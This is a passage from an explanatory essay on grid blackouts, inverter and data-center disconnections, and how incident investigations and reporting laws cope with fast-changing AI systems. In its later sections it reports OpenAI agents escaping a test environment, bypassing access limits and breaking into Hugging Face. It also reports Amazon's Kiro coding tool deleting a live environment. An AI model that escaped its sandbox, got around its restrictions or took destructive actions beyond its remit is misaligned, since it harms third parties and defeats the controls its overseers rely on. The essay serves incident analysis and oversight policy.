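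NERC's recent figures are more encouraging but measure something different. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) reports that operators cut off customers during severe energy emergencies for 22 hours in 2020, 71 in 2021, 56.5 in 2022, none in 2023 and less than half an hour in 2024. These emergencies were mostly generation shortages rather than cascades, and five years is a short record. NERC's *Grid Reliable and Resilient in 2024; However, Emerging Risks Create New Challenges* (2025) reports that transmission outages had become less severe, that crews were restoring service faster, and that "conventional risk" had fallen considerably.

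The following year's report found improvement where the industry had worked hardest and deterioration elsewhere. Conventional power plants performed better in the most difficult winter week of 2025, partly because of winterization (American Public Power Association, 2026). Over the whole year, however, their forced outage rate, a measure of capacity lost to breakdowns, rose to 9.2 percent from the usual 7 to 8. Utility Dive's account of the same report describes aging coal plants and gas plants that now start and stop more often than their designers intended, and insulation does not prevent that kind of wear.

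### A grid that uses up its own repairs

Carreras, Dobson and Newman have an explanation for how repairs can work while blackouts remain about as common. With colleagues, they developed a computer model called OPA in the early 2000s, named after the institutions involved (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the Power Systems Engineering Research Center and the University of Alaska). It simulates a simplified grid day by day over many decades. In its basic form, each day goes as follows:

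1. Demand grows by a tiny amount, equal to about 2 percent a year, and also varies at random.
2. Any line may fail by chance. The program then sends the power over the remaining lines and cuts off customers only if it has to.
3. Each line that has reached its limit may now fail as well, with a fixed probability. The program reroutes the power again and repeats this step until no more lines fail.
4. If there was a blackout, the lines that overloaded during it get slightly more capacity. The program also adds generation over time to keep up with demand.

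If the simulated grid starts with plenty of spare capacity, blackouts are rare, so it gets few upgrades and growing demand gradually uses up the spare capacity. If it starts with too little, frequent blackouts lead to frequent upgrades. Either way, it ends up running close to its capacity, where most blackouts are small but a few are enormous.

The city with three lines illustrates the slow part of this cycle. Suppose it draws 180 units and its demand grows by 2 percent a year. It can safely lose a line until demand passes 200, in the sixth year. After eight years, when demand is about 211, a line fails, each of the other two has to carry more than 105, and the city loses power. The company strengthens all three lines by 10 percent, so the city can again safely lose one, but only until demand passes 220, which happens within three years.

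The repair worked, since the same failure a year later would not have caused a blackout. But each 10 percent upgrade covers only about five years of growth, so if the company upgrades only after blackouts, the city will average one about every five years. With 20 percent upgrades, it would average one about every nine years. In this simplified example, the long-run rate of blackouts depends on how fast demand grows and how much margin each repair adds, and hardly at all on what triggers them.

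In the model, preventing small blackouts can also make large ones more likely. If operators find a way to keep mildly overloaded lines running, the small blackouts stop, and so do the upgrades that used to follow them. Demand keeps rising until many lines are near their limits at once, and when a failure eventually does occur, it disables more of them. Carreras and colleagues claim only that some measures against small blackouts also prevent large ones, while others raise the chance of large ones, sometimes after a delay.

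There are several good objections to the model. Real companies don't wait for a blackout before building, because the N-1 rule requires them to find weak points in advance. A company that strengthened the three lines whenever demand approached the safe limit would avoid the example blackout. The basic model also includes overloaded lines but leaves out voltage collapse, broken alarms and confused operators, which were central to many real cases. Its distribution of blackout sizes resembles the historical one, but Hines and colleagues note that other mechanisms can produce the same pattern.

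The model also has trouble explaining blackouts when demand is flat. American electricity use barely grew for more than a decade after 2007, so repairs should have had time to outpace demand. Yet the Southwest had a blackout in 2011 and Texas had a much worse failure in 2021, and neither resulted from lines slowly filling up. Growth has since returned, with North American consumption rising by 3.6 percent in 2024, according to NERC. The model is most useful for showing that blackouts could stay equally common even if every repair worked, but it doesn't establish that this happened.

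### Solar and wind plants that disconnect together

OPA's simulated grid always has the same kinds of equipment, while real grids keep adding new kinds that can fail in new ways. Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that produce alternating current. When a short circuit makes the voltage dip for a fraction of a second, a large spinning generator usually keeps turning, but an inverter's response depends on its software and protective settings. Because thousands of inverters may have the same settings, one brief fault can shut down many plants at once. Engineers call the ability to stay connected through such a disturbance "ride-through".

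On August 16, 2016, a wildfire in southern California caused short circuits on high-voltage lines. Protective equipment cleared them almost immediately, but solar plants stopped producing about 1,200 MW of power. NERC's inquiry found that many inverters had misread the distorted voltage as a dangerous drop in frequency, while others had paused output because the voltage was low. Manufacturers changed the software so that inverters would wait before reacting to an apparent change in frequency.

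In October 2017 another California fire caused similar faults, and about 900 MW of solar power dropped out. Some inverters had again paused at low voltage, and others had reacted to a very short burst of high voltage. The first repair had prevented shutdowns from misread frequency, but it covered only one of several settings that could shut down a plant.

The problem then appeared in West Texas, where a fault at a gas-fired plant near Odessa on May 9, 2021, led to the loss of about 1,100 MW of solar power, some of it far from the fault. A second disturbance near Odessa in June 2022 removed about 1,700 MW of solar power and some gas-fired generation. In October 2023, FERC ordered NERC to write binding standards for solar and other inverter-based plants. It approved one on ride-through in July 2025, almost nine years after the first California fire. The standard allows exemptions for some older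 equipment. By June 2026, NERC had completed most of its plan for inverters but was still working on ride-through and on checking the plants' computer models, according to the American Public Power Association.

A much larger loss occurred in India on May 13, 2026, when 8,963 MW of renewable power disconnected from the grid at Khavda in Gujarat, the world's largest renewable energy complex. *Inside the Khavda power grid scare* (Singh, 2026) describes the findings of the power ministry's expert committee. At 2:02 p.m. a line elsewhere in western India disconnected and the voltage dipped at Khavda. About a minute later the voltage began to swing up and down roughly once every two seconds, and this continued for several minutes.

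At 2:09:31 the voltage fell to 680 kilovolts on a system meant to run at 765. The plants' inverters correctly responded by increasing their reactive power from about 145 megavars to 900, which raises voltage. But they kept supplying it after the voltage had recovered, which helped push the voltage to 894 kilovolts, 17 percent above normal, 20 seconds after the dip. The high voltage caused generators and lines to disconnect to prevent damage, including 17 major lines in 16 seconds.

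India's national frequency fell to 49.39 cycles per second, below the permitted minimum of 49.5, and automatic load shedding in several regions helped stop the decline. Load shedding worked because the high voltage had disconnected one complex, leaving the rest of the country with an ordinary shortage of generation. The committee suggested fairly general protections, including more lines, rotating machines that steady the voltage, and inverters that can regulate voltage and frequency themselves. Adani Green Energy, one of the companies at Khavda, said its plant followed the grid code and that stability was a responsibility of the whole system. Both statements can be true if the code did not anticipate this sequence.

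### Data centers that drop off the grid

Large data centers have a similar weakness on the demand side. Their computers can't tolerate even a short dip in voltage, so batteries take over when one occurs. On July 10, 2024, equipment in northern Virginia repeatedly switched a faulty line back on, and each attempt made the voltage dip again. Many data centers had backup systems that counted the dips and, after three within a minute, switched to the site's own power until staff reconnected them by hand. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand while the power plants kept running. EE Power's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* dates NERC's review of the incident to January 2025.

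A sudden loss of demand raises frequency and voltage. The American Public Power Association reports that NERC compared it to a large nuclear plant starting up instantly and without warning. Load shedding would make the problem worse by removing more demand. Planners had treated the data centers as separate customers, but if dozens of them react identically to one fault, they behave like a single huge component, much as untrimmed trees gave three lines in Ohio the same defect.

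The losses have grown. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) reports that data centers dropped 1,800 MW of load after a fault in the eastern grid in February 2025, and about 3,000 MW from the PJM region within seconds in 2026. The problem also predates the Virginia incident. A resolution by NERC's board (2026) refers to numerous unexpected disconnections in the eastern and Texas grids since 2022, none of which planning studies had predicted.

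NERC formed a task force three months after the Virginia incident and issued recommendations in September 2025. Grid companies' replies showed that they generally lacked adequate procedures for data centers, so on May 4, 2026, NERC issued *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), an alert at the highest of its three levels. It lists seven actions for grid companies, including modeling how data centers will react to a fault, studying what happens if many disconnect together, and testing new sites where possible at voltages 10 percent above and below normal. Companies should also repeat their studies when a data center expands, changes its settings or changes its use, for example from cryptocurrency mining to AI training.

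Several of these actions address more than the last failure. Fault recorders and a direct line between control rooms and data centers should help with problems nobody has seen yet. But the alert is only advice. Companies had to report their progress by August 3, but NERC said they would face no penalty for not taking the actions.

Texas moved to binding rules sooner. In February 2026, ERCOT engineers presented proposed ride-through requirements at a NERC conference. Large users with 5,728 MW of demand were already operating under ERCOT's connection process, and projects for another 17,000 MW had passed their planning studies or received approval to start. By September, ERCOT was putting mandatory requirements into effect (Bell 2026, *Unpacking Texas' New Grid Reliability Rules For Data Centers*).

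*NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC's standards for data centers passed their final industry ballot in October and that NERC submitted proposals to FERC in November. NERC reached that stage about 28 months after the Virginia incident, while inverter rules took almost nine years to win approval. Experience with inverters contributed to the speed. In a letter to the industry, NERC (2026) cited those lessons to explain why it was working on many tasks at the same time. NERC did apply what it learned from one type of equipment to another, although data centers had several more large disconnections in the meantime.

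The proposed standards may still leave a gap. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that they would apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more. NERC's draft registration criteria in the spring had lower thresholds of 20 MW and 60 kilovolts. Reuters put the number of data centers that disconnected in Virginia at 60, an average of 25 MW each. Unless regulators count neighboring buildings as one site, many data centers in a similar group could be too small for the rules to cover, and the group could still drop off the grid at once.

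## Whether investigations can keep up with AI systems that change within weeks

NERC proposed standards 28 months after the Virginia data center incident, which is quick for a grid regulator. Backup power systems change slowly, so a rule based on a 2024 failure will still fit most of the equipment in 2027. AI software changes much faster. If a company replaces its model several times before investigators explain what went wrong, the investigators' findings may describe a system no longer in use.

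How much this problem matters depends on what AI components do. An AI component is a machine-learning model, or an agent built on one, that advises on, changes or operates an infrastructure system. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, often with little supervision.

### Where AI is already at work

For years, power companies have used machine learning to advise their staff. Utility Dive lists load and weather forecasting, vegetation management and demand response among the current uses. Grid operators use forecasts to decide in advance which plants to start, so a forecast that is too low can leave the grid short of power. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes uses in both planning and daily operation, including software that gives control room staff recommendations at critical moments. Texas RE (2026), the regional body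 that oversees compliance with NERC's standards in Texas, described AI in a March talk as statistics and computing that "supports human decisions".

Language models are at an earlier stage. California's main grid operator, CAISO, agreed to pilot Genie, a tool from the software company OATI, to see whether it could analyze operating procedures and simplify outage management. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, the developers first spent several months interviewing more than 200 CAISO staff, then trained the models on the operator's past outages, procedures and internal dictionaries. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation from the American national laboratory NLR, describes eGridGPT, a control room assistant that is still a research project.

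The grid operators' accounts therefore describe systems that advise people rather than control the grid automatically. Advice can still cause a failure if staff come to rely on it. In September 2026, Utility Dive reported that New York regulators had audited how utilities use AI and found a risk in their "growing dependency" on it.

Some cloud companies have gone further and let AI agents change live systems. Waymo runs driverless taxis on public roads. A taxi fleet isn't infrastructure in the way that a grid is, but Waymo is a rare case in which a regulator has gone back to check whether a repair to an AI system worked.

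### The delays compared

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines more than 50 tests of language models into one index of capability. It found that 17 models took the top position between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median time at the top was about seven weeks. The table shows the delays after three grid failures in periods of that length.

| Event | Main report on the causes | First binding rules |
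|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, August 14, 2003 | April 2004: about 235 days, or almost 5 periods | NERC standards, June 2007: about 1,400 days, or 29 periods |
| Texas freeze, February 15, 2021 | November 2021: 274 days, or 5 to 6 periods | Texas rule, October 2021: about 250 days, or 5 periods. Federal requirement, April 2023: about 775 days, or 16 periods |
| Iberian blackout, April 28, 2025 | March 2026: 326 days, or 6 to 7 periods | Spanish voltage rule, June 2025: 45 days, or less than 1 period |

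The count for Iberia is close to the actual number. Seven models took the lead in Epoch AI's scores between the blackout and the final report, from OpenAI's o3-pro in June 2025 to its GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026.

The Texas and Spanish regulators issued their first rules before the main report on each incident's causes appeared. Both already had a remedy. A slow investigation therefore doesn't always delay repairs, although a regulator that acts early may miss a cause investigators haven't found yet.

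How often a new model tops the index is a poor measure of how often companies replace the AI they use. Epoch AI counts even tiny changes at the top, such as GPT-5 Pro scoring half a point more than GPT-5, which is well within the margin of error. The index also ranks general language models, while a grid operator's wind forecast usually comes from a much smaller model trained on local data. Something better becomes available roughly every seven weeks, but an operator can keep one version for years, and many will, because testing a replacement is expensive. Waymo's school bus recall gives some idea of how quickly a system already in service changes. The company released the software it covers on August 20, 2025, and the corrected version 11 weeks later.

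### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives these dates:

- **May 12:** the first sign of unauthorized activity. A team inside OpenAI noticed some of it in late May.
- **July 11–12:** agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and extended their access.
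- **July 16:** Hugging Face disclosed the breach.
- **July 19–21:** an alert at OpenAI led to an investigation. The company connected its agents to the breach on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.
- **August 26:** OpenAI published its technical report. By then it had paused part of the training of its latest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold.

OpenAI began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

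The investigation was fast, as OpenAI published its report 46 days after the break-in began, less than one of Epoch's seven-week periods. Most of the delay came earlier, in the 68 days between the first sign and the alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded May and June, when the company could have stopped the trouble most easily. The new model came out only eight days after the reports, leaving outsiders little time to check the promised repairs first.

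### Amazon's disputed outages

In December 2025, AWS customers in one region lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking their spending, for 13 hours. The public learned of an AI connection two months later from the Financial Times. According to Reuters' summary of the newspaper's account, engineers had let Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, make certain changes, and the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter and described at least two outages involving AI tools.

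Amazon denied this. It blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured access role, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It pointed out that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. It called the claim about a second event "entirely false".

Both accounts of the first outage could be true. Kiro may have deleted the system, and a badly configured role may have allowed it to. But the two accounts call for different remedies. If the cause was excessive access, Amazon's main remedy, requiring a colleague to review access to live systems, is a good one and will work with any future tool. If part of the cause was the tool's tendency to delete rather than make a smaller repair, Amazon has not announced a remedy. Outsiders can't tell which account is more complete, because the company answered with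 a short rebuttal instead of a postmortem with a timeline.

Amazon's shopping site then had four serious incidents in one week of March 2026, including six hours when customers could not check out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times found two versions of a document for an internal meeting. The first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents over several months, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon calls engineers to address issues caused by use of AI tools* quotes the briefing note as saying the incidents had a "high blast radius", meaning each affected a lot at once.

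Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, it said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". CNBC obtained a note in which a senior vice president said safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements.

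If someone did remove AI from the list of factors, Amazon weakened its ability to learn from the incident at an early step, identifying the cause. Amazon's own explanation also bears on how companies keep old records. Kletz, the chemical engineer who wrote about how organizations forget, wanted companies to keep them where staff would read them. But an AI agent can read thousands of old pages and repeat one as current advice, and the engineer who receives it may not know how old it is. Companies that let agents use their records therefore have to mark or remove the pages that no longer apply.

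### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, schools in Austin and Atlanta reported that Waymo's driverless taxis were passing stopped buses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation in October.

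In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that in some circumstances a taxi that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus would start moving again before the bus switched off its lights or folded in its stop sign. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the recall covers software from the August 20 release until the November 5 release. An update may therefore have introduced the fault around the start of the school year, although the dates alone don't prove it.

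Waymo had already updated all 3,067 vehicles in its fleet by the time it filed the recall on December 10. The Austin school district had sent Waymo a letter citing 19 violations and asking it to stay off the roads when children were traveling to and from school. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it had a software fix. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused to suspend service and said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

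The violations continued after the corrected release. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one in Austin on January 12, about ten weeks later. The taxi stopped for the bus before any other vehicle did. It then sent a question to a human assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

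The recall had dealt with the software, but in this incident the software detected a reason to stop, and the failure came from the person who was supposed to be its backup. This is only one incident, and the NTSB has yet to determine its probable cause, but it resembles AWS' experience with its support system, which failed in a different way after each repair.

In November 2026, a year after the corrected release, NHTSA opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the remedy had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. Waymo told Reuters, in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

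Waymo adopted the repair and kept it in force, but violations continued for at least two months, so the repair fails the third test of lasting hardening. Later changes may have succeeded. The record since March is encouraging, but it includes a summer vacation, when few school buses were on the road, and citations count only the violations that somebody recorded and ticketed. The number of violations per thousand encounters with stopped buses, broken down by software version, would show much more clearly whether the later changes worked.

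### What an update does to a lesson

Investigators of the 1965 blackout could find the relay that started it and confirm the cause by reading its setting. Language models are harder to examine because many generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If an agent takes a destructive step in one of every 500 attempts at a task, an investigator who repeats the task 100 times has about an 82 percent chance of never seeing it.

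Repeating the task also requires the same model, instructions, tools and documents. If the supplier has retired that version of the model, or somebody has corrected the wiki page the agent read, the investigator is testing a different system. Good records of what the agent read and did let investigators reconstruct the sequence of events without running the model again, though they still may not learn why it chose one step over another.

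A new version can also lose abilities that the old one had. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent, and the share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent. GPT-3.5, an older model, improved at the prime number task over the same months.

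The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that this showed a change in behavior rather than a loss of ability. For example, the June version often put formatting marks around its code, which the test counted as a failure even if the code was correct. This is a good objection to the claim that GPT-4 got worse, but the change still matters to a company whose software feeds the answer directly into another program, because the formatting marks would break that program. The study is more than three years old, so its percentages are a poor guide to current models, but the method would work just as well on them.

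A new model can perform better on average than the old one and still fail in situations the old one handled correctly. Suppose the old model handles 950 of 1,000 test situations correctly and the new one handles 970. The new model could have corrected 40 of the old errors and made 20 new ones. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), a study of image recognition by Sijie Yan and colleagues, calls these new errors negative flips. If a company had repaired the old model after an accident, the situation that caused the accident could be among the 20.

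People who work with the model may then misjudge when to trust it. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) with volunteers who learned from experience when to trust a program's recommendations. A more accurate version of the program could make the team perform worse if it made errors in cases where people had learned to trust it. A control room crew that has spent a year learning the weaknesses of one forecasting tool would face the same difficulty when the tool changes.

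Whether a repair carries over to the next model depends on the kind of repair. Unlike a corrected line of code, a correction trained into a model is spread across a huge number of internal values. If the next model is trained from scratch, the developer has to repeat the correction and test it again.

Frequent updates also leave less time to find out whether a repair worked. Suppose a control room assistant gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000 situations of a certain kind, and the control room meets ten such situations a day, or 490 in seven weeks. Even if a repair did nothing, there would be about a 61 percent chance of seeing no dangerous advice in that time. Operators would need about 3,000 situations without a failure, or ten months at this rate, to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. If a new version arrives every seven weeks, the count arguably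 has to start again each time.

### Reasons to think that lessons can keep up

Simulation is one answer to that problem. A developer can run 3,000 simulated situations in an afternoon and repeat them for every version, whereas nobody can recreate the Texas freeze to test a valve. A library of tests based on past incidents could therefore retain lessons better than people do, but it would cover only situations somebody thought to include. A simulation of Waymo's software might have shown the taxi stopping correctly for the bus in the January incident, but left out the assistant who told it to go.

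Software repairs also reach every copy almost at once, which removes most of the delay at the installation stage of the learning loop. Waymo updated its whole fleet before it filed the recall, while the owner of an American power plant may have years to install new freeze protection. But Waymo still had violations after the update, so repairs still need to be verified, however quickly they are installed. A faulty update spreads just as quickly, as CrowdStrike's customers found in 2024.

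AI could shorten investigations too. It can sort through millions of log entries and compare them with earlier incidents much faster than a person can. How much time this would save depends on why an inquiry is slow. The Iberian panel needed records from many companies, and its members had to agree on what those records meant. AI can help read the records, but it can't make a generator's owner hand them over or persuade a regulator to vote. The early warnings at OpenAI could also help only if somebody acted on them.

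Operators can avoid much of the problem by keeping a fixed version of the model and refusing updates until they have tested them. This is probably the best policy for a power company, and the months of preparation for CAISO's pilot suggest that the industry is inclined to be cautious anyway. But a fixed version doesn't receive later safety repairs, and a supplier that runs the model on its own computers may eventually withdraw it. An operator can prevent withdrawal by holding its own copy. Even then, the documents and tools around the model will change, and Amazon's outdated wiki could have misled a fixed version just as easily.

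The most convincing reply is that many good repairs don't depend on the model. The limit AWS put on its server removal tool after the 2017 outage, for example, guards equally well against mistakes by a tired engineer, an AI agent or the agent's successor. Peer review for access to live systems works in much the same way, as does a rule that software may recommend load shedding but only an operator can order it. An investigation that takes 11 months can still produce useful advice of this kind, because it concerns what the system around the model will permit.

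However, such limits work only if the model can't get around them. OpenAI had also restricted what its agents could reach, but in July 2026 the agents bypassed the restrictions. Operators therefore have to retest their limits when a more capable model arrives. Human approval can also weaken, because a person who has approved 500 sensible recommendations in a row may not read the next one carefully.

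For AI components in infrastructure, the speed of investigation therefore matters much more for lessons about how a particular model behaves than for lessons about access, staged releases or the ability to switch a system off. Companies can apply these last three kinds of lessons without waiting to understand the model, and for now most power companies use AI in ways that leave them time to do so.

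### What companies have to report

Investigators can only study incidents they hear about. The Financial Times, not AWS, revealed AI's connection to the December outage, and school districts documented many of Waymo's violations with the help of bus cameras. Governments have started to require reports from AI companies, but the rules differ in what they cover and when they apply.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | When it applies |
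|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider, to a national authority | 15 days, 10 after a death, or 2 after serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | From December 2027 for systems used in infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, the most powerful general models | The model's developer, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | Since August 2025 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of the largest models, to the state's emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
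| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models, to a new state office | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

The EU planned to apply its rules for high-risk AI in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment that took effect in July postponed most of them to December 2027, and those for AI in certain regulated products to August 2028. Supporters of a delay reasonably argued that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready. But the delay means that the reporting duty best suited to power grids has yet to take effect.

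The EU's high-risk category includes AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. A program that decides when to disconnect an overloaded line would probably qualify, but a weather forecast or a coding assistant may not, although either could contribute to an outage. The two-day deadline also applies only if the disruption is serious and irreversible. Because operators usually restore a blacked-out grid within a day or so, a strict reading could exclude most blackouts.

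The American state laws cover the developers of large models, not the companies that use them. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a catastrophe, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It also includes loss of control of a model, if that causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts too, if this clearly raises the risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behavior. The Amazon outages almost certainly fall outside the definition, and a breach like the one at Hugging Face, which began in a test and injured nobody, might as well.

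New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's usual 15 days, but it starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. It makes little difference if a company takes eight weeks to recognize the early signs, as OpenAI did in the spring of 2026. Shorter deadlines also produce less detailed reports, because companies rarely know the cause after three days. AWS took two days to explain an incident caused by a mistyped command, but Microsoft was still preparing its detailed report days after its November outage.

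None of these laws requires companies to report near misses in general, such as the 1977 event at Davis-Besse. Reports of every small error would overwhelm regulators, so a rule would need a threshold. It could require a report whenever an AI component in a live system takes an action its operator had forbidden, whether or not the action causes damage.

Two provisions of the EU law deal directly with systems that change. After a serious incident, a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. Companies must also keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems, for at least six months in most cases. Six months would have been enough for the Iberian panel's first report, which took a little over five, but the final report took almost 11. An authority that wants the evidence to survive a long inquiry will have to order companies,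 soon after the incident, to keep the logs and preferably a copy of the model.
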